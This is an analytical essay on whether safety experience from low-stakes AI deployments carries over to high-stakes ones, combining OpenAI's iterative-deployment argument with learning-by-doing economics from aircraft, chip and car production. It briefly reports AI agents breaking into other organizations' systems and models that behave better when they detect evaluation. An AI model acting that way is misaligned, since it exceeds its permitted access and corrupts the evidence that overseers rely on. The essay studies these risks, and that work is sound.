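# Does safety experience from low-stakes AI deployments transfer to high-stakes ones?

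## The claim that everyday deployment builds safety knowledge

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps and using the lessons of each release to make the next one safer. A company typically starts with uses where mistakes do little harm, such as drafting text or answering questions. It watches for problems, fixes them, and then releases more capable systems for more demanding work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made this a principle of its safety policy. The practice assumes that safety experience transfers, so that what a company learns where failures are harmless is still useful where they could do damage. Economists have studied a related question in factories for decades under the name of learning by doing, which means improvement that comes from producing or operating something.

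OpenAI set out the reasoning in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across all cognitive tasks, to arrive suddenly, with AI going from solving toy problems to changing the world almost overnight. In that case, today's systems would offer few direct lessons about AGI, and developers could only practice for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with the first AGI as one point in the series. On that view, each system resembles its predecessor, and the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system". Holding a system back would mean losing some of that knowledge, so OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

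In its strongest form, the claim is that deployment reveals problems laboratories cannot find. OpenAI does not expect theory to predict every problem in advance, and real users do things that testers never thought of. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in November 2026, after the company's AI agents (systems that take actions with tools over many steps) had broken into the systems of several other organizations. He called those incidents lessons and described contact with reality as the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times story. OpenAI had drawn a similar lesson that July from a long-running model it was using internally, writing in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the episode "reinforced the value of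 iterative deployment".

In the 2025 text, OpenAI also wrote that insights from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future systems. The company thus treats transfer as partial, but doesn't estimate how much transfers. It also foresaw models too risky for ordinary release, and said it might instead use secure test settings, limit access to trusted users, or release tools the AI had built rather than the AI itself. A year later Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, added that iterative deployment was not meant as OpenAI's only safety strategy, and predicted that the emergent behaviors of AI would become increasingly hard to foresee. If he is right, experience becomes more necessary because theory is less reliable, but experience with earlier models also becomes a poorer guide.

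Critics questioned OpenAI's premise that AI progress is continuous. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, whereas some of OpenAI's systems could differ greatly from their predecessors (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator thezvi supported the strategy for the models of 2025 but counted GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research as plausible breaks in continuity. Neither the critics nor OpenAI measured how smooth progress had been. OpenAI infers continuity from the steady growth in what AI models can do for people, but even precise measurements of usefulness would not show that safeguards will keep working. Usefulness can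 grow steadily while a particular safeguard holds for several generations of models, then fails once models become skilled enough to get around it.

### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

The sharpest dispute over the 2025 text concerned GPT-2, a model OpenAI announced in February 2019 that could write a few coherent paragraphs before its output stopped making sense. OpenAI feared malicious uses, so it at first withheld the full model and gave selected news outlets a demonstration version. It then released a partial version and, months later, the full model. In 2025 the company attributed this caution to its earlier view that AGI would arrive suddenly rather than gradually.

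Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had taken part in the discussions about the release, called this a rewriting of history. In posts that Nolan quotes, he said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at every step, which was already iterative deployment, and that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden AGI. He also objected to where the passage placed the burden of proof. He read the passage as treating concerns as alarmist, so that developers should keep shipping unless they have "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

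Brundage has the better case on the facts. The staged release is documented, and Altman has since written that the worry over GPT-2 led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, so the strategy began with that episode. Altman still calls the worry "misplaced", but that judgment relies on hindsight. As thezvi points out, outsiders were demanding an open release of the full model when nobody understood what its effects would be. OpenAI's guess that the model was harmless turned out to be right, but testing it in stages was not a mistake, because OpenAI could still stop the release if the guess proved wrong.

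Who bears the burden of proof matters because knowledge about transfer is so incomplete. Suppose a company has a clean record with a chatbot and wants to put the same model in charge of payments at a bank. If critics have to show that the record does not carry over, the bank will usually get its system, since they will rarely have the evidence. Putting the burden on the company would make the bank wait until the company could show that the record does carry over. OpenAI has moved towards this stricter rule, at least on paper. On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and that they show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the two did not say where the first limit lies,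 who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Low and high stakes

A deployment is low-stakes if a failure does limited harm that can be undone, and high-stakes if a single failure can do severe or irreversible harm. Translating a menu is low-stakes because a clumsy translation does little harm and can be corrected. Either severity or irreversibility is enough to make a deployment high-stakes, so an agent that can delete the only copy of a hospital's records qualifies even if the hospital is small.

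Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, grade losses of control over AI in much the same way. They rated twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun), and distinguished three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control follows the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events, so a deviation can still be expensive.

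That scale grades events after they happen. To judge a use beforehand, Stix and colleagues look at the deployment context (their high-stakes examples are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development), the resources the system can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. The same model can therefore go from low-stakes to high-stakes when someone gives it a password.

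In October 2026, Altman said that the world should accept "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand" in exchange for the benefits of AI, but not catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). Stix and colleagues also use the word "bounded", but their bounded events include damage on a national scale, which Altman presumably did not mean to accept. His second phrase makes understanding a criterion. Deployment is supposed to provide that understanding, so a new kind of high-stakes use fails the criterion at first unless understanding gained elsewhere counts.

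*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) raises a different difficulty by examining what happens when police forces adopt general-purpose AI, models that attempt any task a user can describe in words. Relins and Birks describe an AI-written summary of an incident report. It looks like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may later rely on it to judge whether a safeguarding concern (a worry that a child or a vulnerable adult is in danger) needs urgent action. If the summary omits the crucial detail, the error is as serious as any in police work. They argue that the stakes depend on where an output goes within the organization rather than on the tool. They add that many minor uses together may shape what a police force knows and remembers more than any single major one.

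Their argument is conceptual. They describe how such a case could arise but do not count actual cases, and this point alone could not justify their remedy, a pause on operational use of general-purpose AI in policing. Still, the point weakens the idea that developers can learn safely from low-stakes deployments. A developer that believes its system's errors do little harm may be wrong, and may never find out, because nobody traces the supervisor's decision back to the summary.

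### Learning by doing

The economics of experience starts from aircraft. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright described how the labor needed to build an airplane fell as a factory built more of them. In its usual form, Wright's curve is

L = A·E^θ

where L is the labor (or cost) per unit, A is the labor for the first unit, E is experience, counted as the total number of units built so far, and θ is a negative number that sets how steeply L falls. Doubling E multiplies L by 2^θ, whatever the starting point. The learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative experience doubles, is therefore 1 − 2^θ.

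At a learning rate of 20 percent, 2^θ is 0.8 and θ is about −0.32. A unit costs 80 percent of what the first one did after one doubling, 64 percent after two, and about 11 percent (0.8^10) after ten, when the factory reaches its 1,024th unit. Gains slow as production grows, because the first doubling takes one more airplane and the tenth takes 512.

Economists have mostly measured learning curves for costs, labor hours and defects, not for the risk of catastrophe, so these curves may not predict how the rate of harmful failures per use will change for AI. Every airplane that leaves the factory has a labor cost and therefore adds a data point. A catastrophic failure may not occur once in a million uses, and those uses then give the operator little to improve on. Even where the curve does hold for failures, it describes a rate, and the total can still rise. With a 20 percent learning rate,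 each doubling of cumulative use brings 1.6 times as many new failures as the doubling before it (twice the uses at 0.8 times the rate). That increase is acceptable when failures are minor, but not when even one must be avoided.

Wright's formula also omits the kind of experience that the case for iterative deployment depends on. E counts experience with the product itself, and no term covers experience with a different product, in a different firm, or under different conditions.

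### Four conditions

A lesson from low-stakes experience must pass through four steps before it can make a high-stakes use safer, and a failure at any step stops it. Partial losses also compound. If each step passed on four-fifths of what reached it, about two-fifths would remain at the end.

Deployment builds safety knowledge only if it produces informative events, and a failure is informative only if someone notices it and can work out its cause. Relins and Birks cite a test by Rein, who gave AI models programming tasks with automatic checks and found that code which passed the checks was often still unfit for use. Checking should be easiest in programming. Reviewers will more readily miss a crucial fact left out of a police summary in which every sentence is true. A record with few reported failures can therefore mean that few occurred or that few were detected. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future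 of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of AI's dangers to humanity, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may also expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. For the gravest dangers, nobody can wait for an informative event, because the first catastrophic test may allow no retry.

For deployment to build safety knowledge, the organization must retain what it learns. Economists call the loss of experience through staff turnover, disuse or lapsed routines "organizational forgetting". OpenAI has had high turnover among staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI. It dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied those risks, after both of the team's leaders left in 2024. Nolan reports that in August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said nearly half of the staff who had once focused on such risks had left.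 These departures don't prove that knowledge was lost, because people leave tests, code and documents behind. But the dispute over GPT-2 shows that a company can keep the record of an episode and still disagree about what it learned.

A lesson from one deployment must also apply to the new system or setting. Relins and Birks come close to contradicting OpenAI on this point. Findings about narrow AI, such as face recognition, carried over between deployments because the task and the measure of success stayed the same. General-purpose AI has no settled standard of success, they argue, so findings from one operational context "generalize poorly" to another, and evidence has to be gathered anew for each deployment while it is already in operation. Yet they also hold that bias and the habit of fluent rationalization are dispositions of the underlying models, present in every product built on them.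 If so, a flaw found in a homework helper is at least a warning to a police force whose software runs on the same model, even if nobody can say what form the flaw will take there. Relins and Birks doubt transfer between settings even when the model is the same, while OpenAI's caveat is about transfer between models, whatever the setting. Moving from low-stakes uses today to high-stakes ones later will usually involve both a new setting and a new model.

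Lessons from everyday deployment must reach whoever runs the high-stakes system, which will often be a hospital, an army or a grid operator rather than the company that gathered the experience. OpenAI says it shares safety research and evaluation methods with the rest of the field, but a police force that rents access to a proprietary model cannot inspect the model's internals and has no earlier findings about its own task to consult. Altman's favorite comparison is with aviation. According to 赵, in *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*, he told a conference in September 2026 that flying became safe through a culture of reporting accidents, accumulated experience and federal regulation. Iterative deployment is meant to supply the accumulated experience. But airlines came to change their procedures after a competitor's crash because of accident reports and regulators, and Altman was calling on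 the AI industry to develop such a reporting culture.

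## A model of how experience transfers to a new technology

Wright's curve leaves out the value of experience with a different product. *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1994) works out that value by modeling what producers learn from repetition. In the model, each use of a technology reveals a little about how best to operate it, and a move to a new technology makes some of that information useless. The model is Bayesian, meaning that the producer starts with a rough belief and revises it after each observation, by more when the observation is more informative.

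Every technology in the model has a best setting, which the producer does not know at first. *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1995) gives the example of a production line's speed. One speed works best on an average day, but the best speed on a given day is a little higher or lower because workers are ill or materials differ. The producer chooses a speed beforehand and finds out afterwards what it should have been. For an AI company, the setting might be how readily a filter refuses suspicious requests. A filter that is too strict turns away honest users, and one that is too lax lets harmful requests through.

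Output falls with the square of the gap between the chosen setting and the day's best one, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. The producer does best by choosing its current estimate of the best setting, and the average loss is then x + σ², where x is the producer's remaining uncertainty about the best setting (the variance of its belief) and σ² is the variance of the day-to-day noise. Experience reduces x but not σ². In this model, the producer learns as much from a cautious setting as from a bold one. Developers of real filters learn less from cautious settings, because nobody finds out whether a refused request would have led to harm.

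Two rules govern the remaining uncertainty. After τ uses of the same technology, it falls from x to

σ²x / (σ² + τx)

so learning is slower when readings are noisy, and each further use adds less. When the producer moves to the next technology, it becomes

αx + s²

because the new best setting is the old one multiplied by √α, plus something new with variance s². The parameter α measures transfer: removing one unit of uncertainty about the old technology removes α units about the next. If α is zero, old experience teaches nothing about the new technology. If α is 1 and s² is zero, the two technologies share a best setting and all experience carries over. A "technology" here can be a new AI model, or the same model in a new use that needs different safeguards.

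### The floor on what old experience can teach

The following numbers are an illustration, not estimates for a real technology. Let x = 1 before any use, σ² = 1, α = 1 and s² = 0.25.

| Uses of the old technology | Uncertainty about the old technology | Uncertainty about the next technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.25 |

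Ninety-nine uses cut uncertainty about the old technology to 0.01, and switching to the new technology raises it to 0.26. Unlimited further use of the old technology could only lower that to 0.25, because s² doesn't depend on how well the producer knows the old technology. The producer has to use the new technology to reduce uncertainty below 0.25.

Someone with no experience of the old technology starts on the new one with an uncertainty of 1.25, which falls to about 0.26 after three uses. Ninety-nine uses of the old technology are therefore worth about three of the new one. They can still be worthwhile if they are harmless and the early uses of the new technology are dangerous. The newcomer's uncertainty at the first use of the new technology is nearly five times the veteran's, and the veteran skips the stage at which the newcomer makes the largest mistakes. To that extent the model supports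 OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. But it also implies that a very long record adds almost nothing to a moderately long one. A million harmless uses of a chatbot would reduce the company's uncertainty about the next technology by only 0.01 more than 99 uses would.

Economists often summarize transfer in a single spillover parameter, as Lanier Benkard did for aircraft production. A single parameter can't describe transfer in this model, because the value of more experience with the old technology depends on how much the producer already has. The first use of the old technology reduces uncertainty about the next technology by 0.5, and the hundredth reduces it by 0.0001.

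Three uses is very little practice, and a model with one setting predicts learning that is too fast for complex work. One of the twelve learning curves that Jovanovic and Nyarko fitted covered about 3,100 coronary angioplasties (operations to widen narrowed arteries) by doctors new to the technique. The basic formula fitted best with a single setting, but it explained 31 percent of the variation, and its curve rose too quickly and then flattened while the doctors went on improving. A version that combined an easy task with a complex one made of fifty parts explained 96 percent. This version had five adjustable numbers for fifteen data points, so part of the better fit comes from flexibility, but the doctors did keep improving over hundreds of operations. Losses in the complex task also multiply across its parts, so if a move to a new technology made each of the fifty parts 1 percent less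 effective, the whole would lose about 40 percent.

### Why intermediate steps help

Suppose the producer that has used the old technology 99 times wants to move to a technology two steps ahead. Moving there directly leaves an uncertainty of 0.51 (0.01 + 0.25 + 0.25). Using the old technology once more before moving reduces this by only 0.0001. But using the intermediate technology once reduces the uncertainty after the first move from 0.26 to about 0.21, and the second move adds 0.25, for a total of 0.46. With 99 uses of the intermediate technology, the total would be 0.26.

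This is the formal case for releasing AI in steps, and it depends on the company learning something at each step. A company that rushes an intermediate release without learning from it ends up at 0.51, the same as if it had skipped the step. Trager's ideal of frequent releases with small changes therefore works only if the company has time to study each release before the next.

The model also suggests changing one thing at a time. Replacing a chatbot with a more capable agent that handles payments at a bank changes both the AI system and the setting. If each change adds 0.25 to the uncertainty, making both at once leaves it at 0.51. The company could instead run the new agent in the old, low-stakes setting until it understands the agent well, then move it to the bank with an uncertainty close to 0.25. Only experience at the bank can remove the rest, and failures there are serious.

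Jovanovic and Nyarko prove that using the intermediate technology is always better preparation than using the old one when α is at least 1. To their surprise, it can be worse when α is below 1. In that case, the best settings drift towards a value that the producer knows in advance, so later technologies can be easier to predict than early ones. The producer then has more to learn about the old technology, and a reading of it with the same noise is more informative. With x = 4, σ² = 1, α = 0.25 and s² = 0.1, for example, one use of the old technology leaves an uncertainty of about 0.18 two steps on, and one use of the intermediate technology leaves 0.23. This exception is unlikely to matter much for AI. It requires that the producer still knows little about the current technology and that later technologies become more predictable, whereas Altman expects the emergent behaviors of AI to become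 harder to foresee.

### Large leaps and reluctant experts

After 99 uses of the old technology, a leap of one technology leaves an uncertainty of 0.26, a leap of two leaves 0.51, and a leap of four leaves 1.01. After the leap of four, the producer is about as uncertain as it was before it first used the old technology, but a producer with no experience of the old technology would have an uncertainty of 2 after the same leap. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996), the published version of the model, states the general result that a bigger leap causes a bigger loss of expertise.

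An expert can therefore have good reason to refuse a better technology. This requires a lower α, so the second illustration uses α = 0.5, s² = 0.25 and σ² = 0.3, with each technology 1.5 times as productive as the last for equally knowledgeable users. An expert who knows the old technology perfectly produces 0.70 with it and would expect 0.675 after moving, so the expert stays. A less skilled producer, with an uncertainty of 0.4, expects 0.30 from the old technology and 0.375 from the new one, and so moves. After using the new technology once, that producer does better to move again, which raises their expected output to 0.81, above the expert's 0.70.

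Both of these producers look only at their next result. Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, showed that such overtaking never happens if producers are patient enough, because they accept a loss now in return for higher output later. This reply is convincing for factories, where later output can make up for a temporary loss. It is harder to apply to high-stakes uses, because a hospital can't make up for a death with better results the following year.

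The prospect of losing expertise also discourages people from operating technology they don't understand, and AI agents are weakening that deterrent. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, apply Jovanovic and Nyarko's loss of expertise to programmers, who rarely work in unfamiliar programming languages. They followed 5,346 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In the month when developers adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the average number of languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from 0.9. Some may have adopted the agent because a project already required a new language, so it may not have caused the whole increase. Quispe and Xu do not claim that the developers learned these languages. The developers can now deliver software in them by directing an agent and checking its work, so they can move to a new technology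 without first gaining the experience this once required.

### Learning where mistakes are cheap

The closest economic parallel to the argument for low-stakes deployment is a related model of careers in *Stepping Stone Mobility* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996). A farmer works for two periods and grows either apples or bananas in each. A beginner's mistakes destroy less of an apple crop than of a banana crop. One period with either crop teaches the farmer everything about it and something about the other. Switching from bananas to apples is never the best plan. Switching from apples to bananas can be, because the farmer's early mistakes destroy less, but only if enough of what the farmer learns from apples applies to bananas.

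The amount of transfer required can be large. Suppose a beginner loses a tenth of the apple crop or half of the banana crop to mistakes, and both periods count equally. By the paper's formula, a period of growing apples must then remove at least about 58 percent of the farmer's uncertainty about bananas. If it removes less, the farmer does better by growing one crop throughout, whatever the price of bananas. Starting with apples has to beat both starting with bananas and never growing them. For high-stakes AI, starting with low-stakes uses easily beats starting with high-stakes ones, because practicing on something like a power grid is so dangerous. Keeping the system in low-stakes uses is a much stronger alternative, and a small amount of remaining uncertainty may be enough to make it the better choice.

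The evidence from careers is mixed. Jovanovic and Nyarko, who regard wheat as riskier than pulses, found in a survey of Indian farms that farmers aged 25 planted a quarter of their land with wheat in one growing season, while farmers aged 75 planted 60 percent. Differences in landholding did not account for the pattern, but age and land together explained only about 2 percent of the variation. They also cite a study in which workers moved to more complex jobs over twelve years, from 3.35 to 4.84 on a ten-point scale. But people with higher cognitive ability were the most likely to move to complex work, so early jobs may partly reveal who is suited to later ones instead of teaching the necessary skills. A clean record in low-stakes AI use is similarly ambiguous, because the company may have learned how to operate its models safely or may only have found one that does well at easy work.

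### What the model leaves out

The producer in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model can always try again. A mistake reduces output for only one period, and every use gives a reading to learn from. Rare catastrophes don't give a reading at every use. If a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster at each use, 99 uses will pass without a disaster about 91 percent of the time, and the operator can hardly distinguish it from a perfectly safe system. The model also leaves out irreversible harm. One of several models of the best pace of adoption in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) separates learning by doing from learning by waiting. Learning by doing risks irreversibly scaling up a dangerous technology, and some side effects become visible only with time.

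Jovanovic and Nyarko also assume that the producer knows which setting matters and how different the next technology is likely to be. Real producers can overlook the setting altogether. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (*Learning Through Noticing*, 2014) studied seaweed farmers who paid no attention to the size of their pods, although trials suggested that the pods were far from the best size. Access to the trial data did not change what the farmers did, and they changed only after the researchers gave them summaries that pointed out the relationship they had missed. According to Hanna and colleagues, even very experienced people can keep missing important features of the data they already have. An AI company that logs every conversation is in the same position if the logs contain signs of a hazard that nobody has thought to look for.

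A production line also runs the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it. The engineer's readings are too high about as often as they are too low, so the errors cancel out over many uses. An AI model with evaluation awareness recognizes that it is probably being tested and may behave better during the test. The readings would then all be off in the same direction. Suppose that in the first illustration every reading is off by 0.5 in that direction. After 99 uses the producer calculates an uncertainty of 0.01, while the true squared error is about 0.25. Further readings reduce the calculated uncertainty without reducing the true error.

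## Transfer between products and generations

The Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, is a good test of whether experience lasts and whether it carries over to a similar product, because Lockheed's orders were erratic and the company introduced a new version partway through production. Lockheed built 250 of the planes between 1970 and 1984. For *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard obtained the company's direct labor figures for 238 individual planes.

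Labor per plane fell over the first 112 planes, and Wright's curve fits this decline well, with a learning rate of 30 percent. Plane 112, in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first plane had taken. The hours then rose to a new peak at plane 181 in March 1980. Wright's curve can't account for this rise, because it predicts labor from cumulative output, which never falls.

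Benkard checked whether something other than lost experience had raised the hours per plane. A strike in late 1977 coincided with the early part of the rise, but the peak came more than two years later. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll, hours per plane would have been highest when output was lowest, yet they peaked when output was high. Building two versions side by side might have required extra labor, but production of the new version kept getting less efficient for about two years after its introduction, while the number of versions stayed the same.

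### Forgetting and overlap

Benkard's own explanation adds two parameters to Wright's formula. One of them, δ, is the share of experience that survives each month. The other, λ, is the spillover parameter: what Lockheed learned about one model from building a plane of the other, as a fraction of what it learned from building the model itself. Three of the four L-1011 versions shared a fuselage, so Benkard treats them as a single standard model. The L-1011-500 had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors, and a different galley and cargo compartment. Lockheed's experience with each model in month t is then

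E_standard(t) = δ·E_standard(t−1) + q_standard(t−1) + λ·q_500(t−1)

E_500(t) = δ·E_500(t−1) + q_500(t−1) + λ·q_standard(t−1)

where q is the number of planes of that model completed in a month. Each E then goes into Wright's formula for its own model. If δ and λ both equal 1, Lockheed forgets nothing and all its experience carries over, so E is simply the total number of planes built.

The monthly estimate of δ is 0.96, which means that by the end of a year Lockheed retained about 61 percent of the experience it had at the start (0.96^12 ≈ 0.61). Adding only forgetting to the standard curve explained more than three-quarters of the variation that the curve had left unexplained.

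An organization can forget even when none of its members do. Lockheed's output ranged from 4 to 42 planes a year. The company laid off workers when orders fell, and often could not get the same people back when orders recovered. Its union contract made the losses worse by letting senior workers claim vacancies or displace junior colleagues during layoffs. A single opening could change who did as many as ten jobs.

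Forgetting also limits how much experience a factory can accumulate. At a steady two planes a month, E levels off at 2/(1 − 0.96), or 50 planes' worth, however many planes the factory builds. Only faster production raises that limit. In Benkard's simulations, building a single model at 40 planes a year would have taken about 15 percent less labor per plane than Lockheed's actual schedule. If an AI company's safety experience fades similarly, the total number of conversations its models have held is a poor guide to what the company knows now. Recent use, and recent study of that use, would matter more.

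Benkard estimated λ at 0.70, which he interprets as an overlap of about 70 percent in production tasks. His learning exponent of −0.63 implies that the first L-1011-500 needed 0.70^(−0.63), or about 1.25, times as much labor as a standard model would have at the same point. Building the two in equal numbers would have kept labor about 11 percent higher than building only one. λ is the least stable of his estimates, ranging from 0.70 to 0.79 depending on what else the equation includes. In one version it is too imprecise to rule out complete transfer.

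The losses from forgetting and from switching models compound. On these estimates, if Lockheed had closed the line for a year and reopened it with the L-1011-500, it would have started with 43 percent (0.61 × 0.70) of its earlier experience. The first plane would have needed about 70 percent more labor than a standard model built just before the line closed.

Benkard regards 0.70 as an upper bound on transfer between different aircraft programs. The two L-1011 models had an unusual amount in common, since the same workforce built them in the same plants, and in later years on a single line. A different aircraft has its own parts and procedures, so it should share fewer tasks. This is an inference, because the data cover only one program, but it fits the large amounts of labor that manufacturers usually need when they begin a new aircraft. For an AI company, going from a chatbot to an agent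 that makes payments looks more like starting a new aircraft program than building a shorter version of the same aircraft, because a chatbot cannot make the agent's worst errors, such as sending money to the wrong account.

### Generations of memory chips

Transfer was weaker still in a study of computer memory. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) followed 32 firms from 1974 to 1992 through seven generations of DRAM, the chips computers use as working memory. Learning in this industry mostly means raising the yield, the share of chips that work. As much as 90 percent of a new chip's early output can be faulty, and with experience the figure can fall below 10 percent. Because the share of faulty chips is a failure rate, it is a closer parallel to safety than labor hours are.

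Costs fell by an average of 20 percent with each doubling of experience. A firm learned about three times as much from making an extra chip itself as from another firm making one, whether or not the other firm was in the same country. But the rest of the industry had typically produced more than three times as much as any one firm, so a firm gained more experience from its rivals' combined production than from its own.

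To measure transfer between generations, Irwin and Klenow added the previous generation's output to a firm's experience and estimated what fraction of that output's value carried over. The table gives their estimates for each new chip. K and M stand for thousands and millions of bits.

| New chip | Value of one chip of the previous generation, in new chips |
|---|---|
| 16K | 0.36 |
| 16K, 5-volt version | about 0 |
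| 64K | 0.31 (not statistically significant) |
| 256K | 0 |
| 1M | 0.13 |
| 4M | 0 |
| 16M | 0 |

Irwin and Klenow conclude that transfer between generations was weak, and "marginally significant in only two of seven". The entry and exit of firms support this conclusion. Seven firms that had never made DRAM successfully entered the market with the 64K chip, while five experienced firms left. If experience with the 16K chip had been a great advantage, the newcomers should have struggled.

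The zero estimates are more informative than the 64K estimate, whose margin of error includes everything from no transfer to about 0.7, the figure for the two L-1011 models. Irwin and Klenow also had no data on firms' costs, so they inferred them from market prices and market shares, using a model of how the firms competed. A mistake in that model could distort their findings about learning.

Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. He found that learning between generations was "pervasive" and suggested that it could explain why Intel led the market through several generations. Intel's lead could have had other causes, such as patents or loyal customers, but one would expect a lasting leader if experience carried over.

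Both findings could be right. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) reports that new chips often require major changes to the manufacturing process. Transfer would be stronger for EPROMs if new EPROMs kept more of the old process than new DRAMs did. This is a conjecture, but it fits Benkard's view that experience carries over through shared tasks.

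The disagreement could also come from the methods. Siebert (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms*, showed that estimates of learning in DRAM depend on how economists treat firms that sell several generations at once. Such a firm knows that making more of one chip lowers the price it can get for another. When Siebert allowed for this, his estimate of the learning rate rose to around 20 percent. Irwin and Klenow's estimates of transfer use the same kind of price data, so they may be sensitive to similar choices. Applying one method to both kinds of chip would help settle this. Meanwhile, a company can't assume that experience will transfer to its next product at the rate measured for another company's earlier product, even within the same industry.

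### New workers and new products at a car plant

Cars ought to be an easier case because, as Appleyard and colleagues point out, a new car rarely requires much change to the manufacturing process. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) studied detailed records of defects in nearly 200,000 cars that one assembly plant made in a year. The plant had just redesigned its cars and reorganized its assembly line. Defects fell from about 70 per car in mid-August to about 20 eight weeks later, and to around 10 for much of the rest of the year. Defects per car halved with each tenfold rise in cumulative output, a learning rate of about 19 percent per doubling.

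The plant also examined 15 to 20 finished cars a day and graded every fault by severity. The most serious faults, such as headlights that failed to turn on, declined faster than trivial ones. Levitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the plant focused on them. This gives some support to the idea that experience improves safety, but these faults were common enough to turn up in a small daily sample, so the plant had plenty of examples to learn from.

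Seven weeks after production began, the plant added a second shift. Its workers were new to the job and had spent one week watching the first shift. From the start they made no more defects than the first shift was making by then, so they skipped the period of 70 defects per car. Over the year they averaged 5 to 10 percent fewer defects than the first shift. Levitt and colleagues infer that the plant stored much of what it had learned in its equipment and organization. They can't completely rule out that the first shift's workers passed everything on in that week, but that wouldn't explain why the newcomers did better than their colleagues.

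Experience carried over less well to new products than to new workers. Seventeen weeks into production, the plant introduced a second model on the same platform, with a similar frame and powertrain. Its defect rate started lower than the first model's had, but well above the first model's rate at that point, and took four weeks to fall to the first model's level. A third model, a specialized version of the first, followed 13 weeks after the second. Over the last 12 weeks of the year, it still had about 16 defects per car, while the other two had about 8. By then the workforce was experienced, and the plant already had the equipment and procedures that had worked so well for the second shift.

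Introducing new models also raised the defect rate of an existing one. The first model's defect rate rose by less than 10 percent when production of the second model started up, and by almost 30 percent when production of the third did. Levitt and colleagues suggest that solving the third model's problems drew resources away from the first, the model most similar to it. Similarity between products should help experience carry over, but it can also make them compete for the same experts. If an AI company moves its safety engineers to a new agent because its older chatbot has a good record, the chatbot may begin to make more mistakes.

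### Learning as deliberate work

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found the same competition for experts in chip factories, where debugging new processes took scarce engineers away from improving existing ones. The two tasks compete because learning takes work. In their account, yields rose through deliberate efforts to improve them, not simply because factories made more chips. Economists who use output as a measure of experience can miss this, because output and effort usually grow together. With AI they may not. A popular chatbot can answer millions more questions without anyone studying more of its failures, in which case its developer would gain little experience from the added use.

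When companies moved a new process from development to manufacturing, they lost some knowledge because it was true only of the site where engineers had developed the process. Appleyard and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid because making a chip took more than a hundred steps, many of which depended on "art and know-how rather than science", and engineers could not easily reproduce them on different equipment. Hatch and Mowery found that companies introduced new processes more successfully if they had dedicated development facilities, put them near the factory, and used the same equipment in both places.

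Companies could also recover some of the loss by sharing knowledge between plants. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who wrote in 1982 that plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, Vermont, regularly compared the causes of faults in their 64K chips. When one plant found a way to raise its yield, the other quickly adopted it, and yields rose at both sites. The plants knew what to copy because they were making the same chip and could measure each source of faults separately.

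An AI developer's closest equivalent to duplicate equipment is a test environment with the same tools, permissions and kinds of data as the real deployment. Tests in a simplified environment can still find faults in the model, but they will miss faults that depend on a bank's payment software or a hospital's records, much as a development line could not reveal the peculiarities of the factory's machines.

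### Repeated reactor designs

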